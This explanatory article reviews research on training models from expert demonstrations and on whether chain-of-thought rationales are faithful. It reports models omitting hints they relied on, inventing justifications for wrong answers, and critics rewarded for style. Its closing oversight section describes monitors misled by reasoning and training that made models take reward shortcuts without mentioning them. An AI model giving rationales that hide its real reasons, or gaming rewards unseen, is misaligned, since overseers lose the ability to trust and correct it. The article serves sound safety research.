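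These tasks also suit the critic unusually well. It is prompted to decide which math answer is correct, and on Countdown it can do that with a little arithmetic, so it works almost like a verifier. DeepMath is harder because the critic may have to solve the problem itself. In one example, it evaluates a double integral before choosing between two answers. The gap between RARO and training with a verifier was 3.3 points on Countdown and 8.7 on DeepMath with the 7B model.

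The critic was also useful after training. When the 7B model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. RARO needs more training steps than training with a verifier does, and each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

The likelihood reward failed almost completely on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suggest that the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information. The reward also favors the exact expression GPT-5 wrote, even when several others equal 24. In one of the two versions they tried, every expert answer with a probability below about 1 in 22,000 received the same minimum reward. Almost any poem falls below that, so this version could teach the model practically nothing about poetry. The other version avoided this problem by averaging over tokens, and the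 table reports whichever version did better.

For poetry, only GPT-5 judged the results. It scored the poems for literary quality and for how well they followed the prompt, then compared each with the poem from the Poetry Foundation. RARO's average score was 77.3 out of 100, compared with 65.4 for imitation and 54.0 before training. No human readers took part, and people might not rate the poems the same way. Training was also less stable than in mathematics, with rewards that rose and fell repeatedly.

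### Why rationalization helped only the largest model

Rationalization, in which the model reasons toward a known answer, did much worse than imitation on Countdown. On DeepMath, it did about as well as imitation for the 1.5B model, hurt the 3B model, and raised the 7B model's score above both imitation and no training. Cai and colleagues attribute the poor Countdown result to the small model's inability to write good rationales. They also had the model write a rationale for every expert answer, whereas STaR does this only for questions the model has failed.

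A rationale for a known Countdown answer can go straight to the right expression and check it. A model trained on such rationales learns to write as if the answer were already known, which doesn't help it solve a new puzzle. The 7B model was probably good enough at mathematics, though, to write real derivations for many DeepMath answers. Training on these derivations would encourage it to write out its steps, which it would learn to skip by imitating bare answers. Skipping steps could also explain why imitation left the model slightly worse than before.

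Size can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues found that hinted rationales badly hurt Qwen3-8B's performance. That model already reasoned well, whereas the Qwen2.5 models that Cai and colleagues used had no special training in reasoning. Rationalization may help only when seeing the answer lets a model write better rationales than it normally would, but these experiments didn't test that directly.

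### Learning to score each step

RARO's critic judges whole answers, while *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic that can score every token of the reasoning. The method learns from experts' written reasoning, so finished answers alone are not enough. People wrote this reasoning for the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and language models wrote it for the medical and general science questions.

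Their critic learns to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the experts' reasoning and any of the model's own attempts that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer, and copies of the experts' reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. If the critic gives a token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, the token's reward is

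log D − log(1 − D).

The researchers gave this reward at every token, at every fifteenth token or only at the end. Their method beat imitation in seven of nine comparisons, but this count is somewhat generous because it uses the best of the three versions for each model and subject. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for imitation and 89.0% for training with a verifier. Rewarding every token lowered the model's score to 38.4%, because the critic's errors could then distort its training at more points.

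Scores for individual tokens are still useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in otherwise correct GSM8K solutions. The largest drop in a Llama-based critic's reward came within seven tokens of the error 80.6% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance.

The method has no separate verifier, but it compares final answers, which for arithmetic and multiple choice is nearly the same as using a verifier. An essay has no final answer to compare, and Fanconi and colleagues didn't test open-ended tasks.

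### Does the policy learn quality or only the signs of it?

A critic trained only to tell expert text from model text can succeed by learning the expert's style, and the model can then earn rewards by copying that style. Fanconi and colleagues measured this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. When the critic was trained to treat all expert reasoning as good and all of the model's as bad, its reward correlated with correctness at only 0.18, and the trained model scored 31%. When the model's attempts also counted as good if their final answers matched the expert's, the correlation rose to 0.47 and the score to 56%. Adding the planted errors raised the correlation to 0.54 and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but hardly changed the model's score.

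In that experiment, the critic learned to reward good reasoning mainly because it could compare final answers. RARO has some of the same protection on math problems because a bare number has almost no style to copy. The surest way to match the expert's answer is to get the problem right. Cai and colleagues measured accuracy with a program that was not used in RARO's training, so the improvement in mathematics is real.

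A poem has far more style to copy, and the critic's judgment of it is much harder to trust. In one example, the 7B critic compares two poems about remembering the dead and describes one as an "abstractus timeframe-filled poem". This explanation is close to nonsense, but the critic's verdict still determines the policy's reward. A policy only has to avoid the flaws its critic can detect, so a small critic could reward legal advice that sounds like a lawyer's but omits a crucial clause.

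Human judges don't fully solve this problem, since Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers gave high ratings to models that had copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. A better test would be to train a model with RARO on tasks where a program can check the answers, but to keep that program out of training. For example, the model could learn from human-written proofs with no verifier, then write new proofs in a form that a proof-checking program can test. If its proofs fooled the critic more often but the program accepted no more of them, the model would have learned only what proofs look like.

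## Are the generated rationales the reasoning that produced the answer?

A model trained by any of these methods might write a rationale for the 24 puzzle that ends in 8/(3 − 8/3). A reader could ask whether the person who published that answer found it the same way, and whether the rationale is valid, meaning that its steps are true and support the answer. Anyone relying on the model would also want to know whether it would have given the same answer without the rationale.

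A rationale can have one of these properties without the others. Alex found a solution with a spreadsheet, so a derivation starting from 3 − 8/3 = 1/3 could be valid without resembling anything Alex did. A model that has memorized the puzzle could write the same derivation without using it to produce the answer. A model's answer could also depend entirely on a chain with two mistakes that cancel out. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written rationale reflects the computation that produced the answer, and dependence is the part of it that researchers can test most easily.

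No training signal in these methods measures whether a rationale matches the writer's thoughts, because the data don't record those thoughts. The signals reward valid reasoning only to the extent that it leads to better answers or predictions than invalid reasoning.

### Right answers from circular arguments

Zelikman and colleagues collected cases in which their model gave the right answer with a bad rationale. One question is about a singer on a large stage who caught his foot on a wire and "had a small what?" The model's rationale is that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, that he would stumble, and that the answer is therefore "stumble". In another case, a squirrel has run home and the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking. The rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree. STaR's filter can't reject rationales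 like these, because it checks only the final answer.

Sometimes the answer even contradicts the rationale. In one question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the options include an airport and a train station. A version of the model trained with hints generates a rationale for the airport, then answers "train station", which was marked as correct in the hint. The airport is arguably the better answer, so in this case the filter would reward the model for an answer that contradicts its own sensible rationale.

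More bad rationales get through when the right answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of 100 questions and gets all of those right, then guesses on the rest and writes a rationale to match each guess. With five options, about ten guesses are correct, so ten of the 60 rationales that pass are bad. With yes/no questions, about 25 of 75 are bad. If the answer is a five-digit sum, almost no guesses pass. Zelikman and colleagues found that a wrong step in arithmetic nearly always led to a wrong answer.

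Further rounds of training don't necessarily remove bad rationales. In the three-rationale example, guessing became rarer because tables and equations led to the right answer more often. But if circular arguments accompany the right answer as often as sound ones do, they won't become rarer for that reason.

The crowdworkers' preference for STaR's rationales doesn't show that the model used them to reach its answers, either. Zelikman and colleagues told the crowdworkers which answer was correct and asked which explanation justified it best, so the preference measures, at most, whether a rationale is convincing.

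### Cutting a rationale short

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its rationale by altering the rationale and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). For each question in eight multiple-choice tests, the model wrote 100 rationales, most of them three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each rationale off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time.

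On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, giving the model the full rationale instead of none changed its answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model mostly didn't need help with the science questions. It scored 96% on the easiest set with or without a rationale, whereas on AQuA the rationale raised its score from 28% to 43%. But the need for help doesn't fully explain how much the rationales influenced the answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, they had the second-largest influence but raised the score by only about one point.

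Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in rationales. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the rationale, the model continued from there and reached 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although the question still contained the correct figures.

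The model was no more accurate with rows of dots in place of the rationale than with no rationale, so extra tokens alone didn't help it. Rewording the rationale made little difference, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry hidden information. Smaller models often depended on their rationales more than larger ones, so these results are a poor guide to today's frontier models, which can do far more without a written rationale.

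A rationale can be true even if the answer doesn't change, because a model might multiply two numbers internally and also write out the method it used. If the answer does change, the rationale may still be incomplete, because something else may have influenced both the rationale and the answer.

Researchers can test for such influences by slipping hints about the answer into questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic published in April 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented arguments for those answers.

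But a rationale can leave out a hint without inventing a reason. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore evidence that rationales leave out important causes, but they don't measure the share that are false.

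### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

Reinforcement learning could make a model depend more on its reasoning, since useful reasoning leads to more correct answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers.

Their first measure is the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR). If a rationale has T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after the question and the first k tokens. Then

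CIR = average over k = 1, …, T of JS(p_k, p_T).

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are the same and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 for the first 80% of the rationale and 0.9 after that. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.37, so the CIR is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the CIR is 0, since cutting the rationale short doesn't change the answer's probability.

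For the other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the rationale and have GPT-4o-mini guess it twice, once from the question and the rationale and once from the rationale alone. The rationale scores 1 if the two guesses agree and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid, so an argument with a false step can score 1 on SR if it is clear, and the model may depend on it completely.

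Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the 40 tasks with a reward based only on its answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, so the answer was mostly determined before the model wrote the rationale. Both measures increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The researchers then trained other copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these copies did about five points better on average than the ones that wrote rationales. On the other tasks, the copies that wrote rationales did 18 points better. This is good evidence that the low scores reflect the model not needing its rationale on those tasks, rather than some oddity of the measures.

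Training raised the CIR on Countdown, which requires a search that a small model probably can't complete in one pass. Many of the other tasks may have been easy enough to solve with shortcuts. The main results come from a 3-billion-parameter model with no earlier training in long reasoning. They show that rewarding answers is not enough to make a rationale affect the answer, but not how often frontier models' rationales have no effect on their answers to hard problems.

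### Text that training has no reason to remove

One explanation for why a model would keep writing a rationale that it doesn't use is *vestigial reasoning*, text that survives training without serving a purpose.

The way reinforcement learning weights tokens makes this plausible. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, every token in an attempt gets the same weight. Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a useless phrase appears in two of the correct attempts and six of the wrong ones, its total is 3.46 − 3.46 = 0, so training makes it neither more nor less common. If the phrase happens to appear in three correct attempts instead of two, training makes it more common, although it contributed nothing.

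In an experiment with simulated loan applications, a model had to learn a hidden rule for approving or rejecting people, for example by nationality. The trained model wrote a rationale before each decision. When a researcher forced it to decide immediately, it made mostly the same decisions and was slightly less accurate.

The rule can even make training favor rationales that omit the deciding factor. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants with a *negative* net income. Early in training, rationales that mention income will usually treat a higher income as a reason to approve, which leads to the wrong decision. Rationales that never mention income lead to the right decision more often, so they become more common, while the model learns to use income internally. By the end of training, the rationales leave out the real reason, though nothing in training rewarded concealment as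 such.

A penalty on length would probably remove much of this idle text, but it could also encourage the model to compress the useful steps until people could no longer read them. The evidence for vestigial reasoning comes mostly from small experiments on tasks that a model can do in one pass. On a problem that needs written steps, attempts without them would fail, so training would preserve the steps.

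### Making the answer depend on the text

Yu and colleagues found that training on a few good example rationales before reinforcement learning led to much higher CIR, SR and accuracy. For eight tasks where CIR and SR were close to zero, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write rationales as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the rationales but not the final answers. After 64 examples and the usual reinforcement learning, average CIR was about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Without the examples, CIR ended near 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples.

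They also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Training on either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its rationale, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and still found an improvement. A model could similarly inflate its CIR by learning to answer badly when given a truncated rationale, which would make it look more dependent on the rationale without making the rationale more faithful.

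Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, enforce dependence more directly by hiding the question. The model reads the question and writes a rationale of limited length, 100 tokens for the word problems in GSM8K. The program then removes the question, and the model has to answer from the rationale alone. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text of the rationale. The reward is

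R = ln p(answer | rationale) − ln p₀(answer | rationale₀),

where p₀ and rationale₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model. A rationale earns more if it makes the correct answer more probable than the original model's rationale does. A further penalty keeps the trained model's writing close to the original's, to discourage private codes.

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in this way and compared the results with the same kind of training with the question left in view. Accuracy in percent was:

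| Test | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP, simpler word problems | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

The GSM8K score fell six points when the question was hidden. A simpler version of the same training, also with the question hidden, reached 62.2%, so hiding the question may account for only about one of those points. The drop was larger on MMLU.

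When the researchers corrupted the rationales, for example by deleting words or replacing characters, the models trained with the question hidden usually lost more accuracy than those trained with it visible. The extra loss averaged 25 points on ARC-Challenge and five on GSM8K. On addition, they lost slightly less, because both kinds of model already depended on every digit. The trained Llama model's rationales also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the GSM8K answers, which is evidence that the rationales contained ordinary language rather than a private code.

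Even so, the model reads the question before it writes anything, so it could work out the answer first and then write a justification that includes it. The final answer would still depend completely on the text, and corrupting the text would do just as much damage, but the rationale wouldn't be how the model reached its answer. Viteri and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice but don't claim full faithfulness. Their method guarantees that a rationale is *sufficient* for reaching the answer, just as a published proof lets a reader reach the theorem without learning how the mathematician found it.

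### Could people supply the true record?

Psychologists have long disputed how well people can describe their own thinking, so asking a writer may not settle whether a rationale matches the thoughts behind an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't identify what caused their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

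Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and make it swing. When people got stuck, Maier set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within a minute. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

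This resembles the tests in which researchers gave hints to Claude and R1, although the percentages aren't comparable. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who don't know why they did something fall back on common beliefs about what usually causes such behavior. A shopper mentions the quality of the knit because quality is a normal reason to choose stockings. The shopper's explanation sounds sensible whether or not it is true, and models learn from a great deal of text containing similar ones.

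In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that failures like these arise when researchers ask people why they did something, often after the event, and about causes they may never have noticed. They thought reports were more reliable when people say their thoughts aloud while working, without explaining them, because the words then come from what is already in short-term memory. Speaking this way may slow people down, but it mostly doesn't change the course of their thinking, whereas asking them for reasons can.

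Someone thinking aloud about the 24 puzzle might say that 3 times 8 is 24, but that this leaves a 3 and an 8. A recording would preserve failed attempts like this, which a published answer omits. It still might not show where the idea of dividing by a fraction came from, because the idea may just occur to the solver. Ericsson and Simon accept that people can't report such steps when only the result reaches their attention, so the two positions are closer than they appear. People can often report what they were thinking about but are much worse at reporting what caused it.

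Most human rationales in training data are the less reliable kind, because people wrote them to explain an answer they already had. Some are also poor explanations. Zelikman and colleagues found that one version of the human-written set for CommonsenseQA repeated "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. A model could match such a dataset perfectly without choosing answers any more like people do.

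Human explanations that someone has checked can still be a useful standard for judging whether a rationale is valid. Recordings of people thinking aloud would be a better standard for the process of solving a problem, though a theorem can take weeks and few people would think aloud for that long. Even if a model's rationale matched such a recording perfectly, the match would not show whether the model's answer depended on the rationale it generated.

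### Why the difference matters for oversight

Developers use one model to read another's reasoning and catch harmful plans before the second model acts on them. The usefulness of this monitoring depends on whether the reasoning reveals the considerations that determine what the model does, and much less on whether it resembles a person's reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google counts this kind of monitoring among its most effective techniques.

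A rationale can also mislead the monitor. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison included. Plausible justifications may have led the monitor to overlook violations, or the two related models may tend to miss the same problems. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

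Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative if the reward depends on that reasoning. Developers can create this problem by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three Claude models.

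Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how training on the reasoning changes what a model writes. The results come from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, and they concern shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. During training, the terms the model used when openly discussing shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline.

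The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, so a monitor reading its reasoning could have caught many of them. But the features associated with shortcuts had become 26% more common in the solutions, while anyone judging progress by the wording alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.
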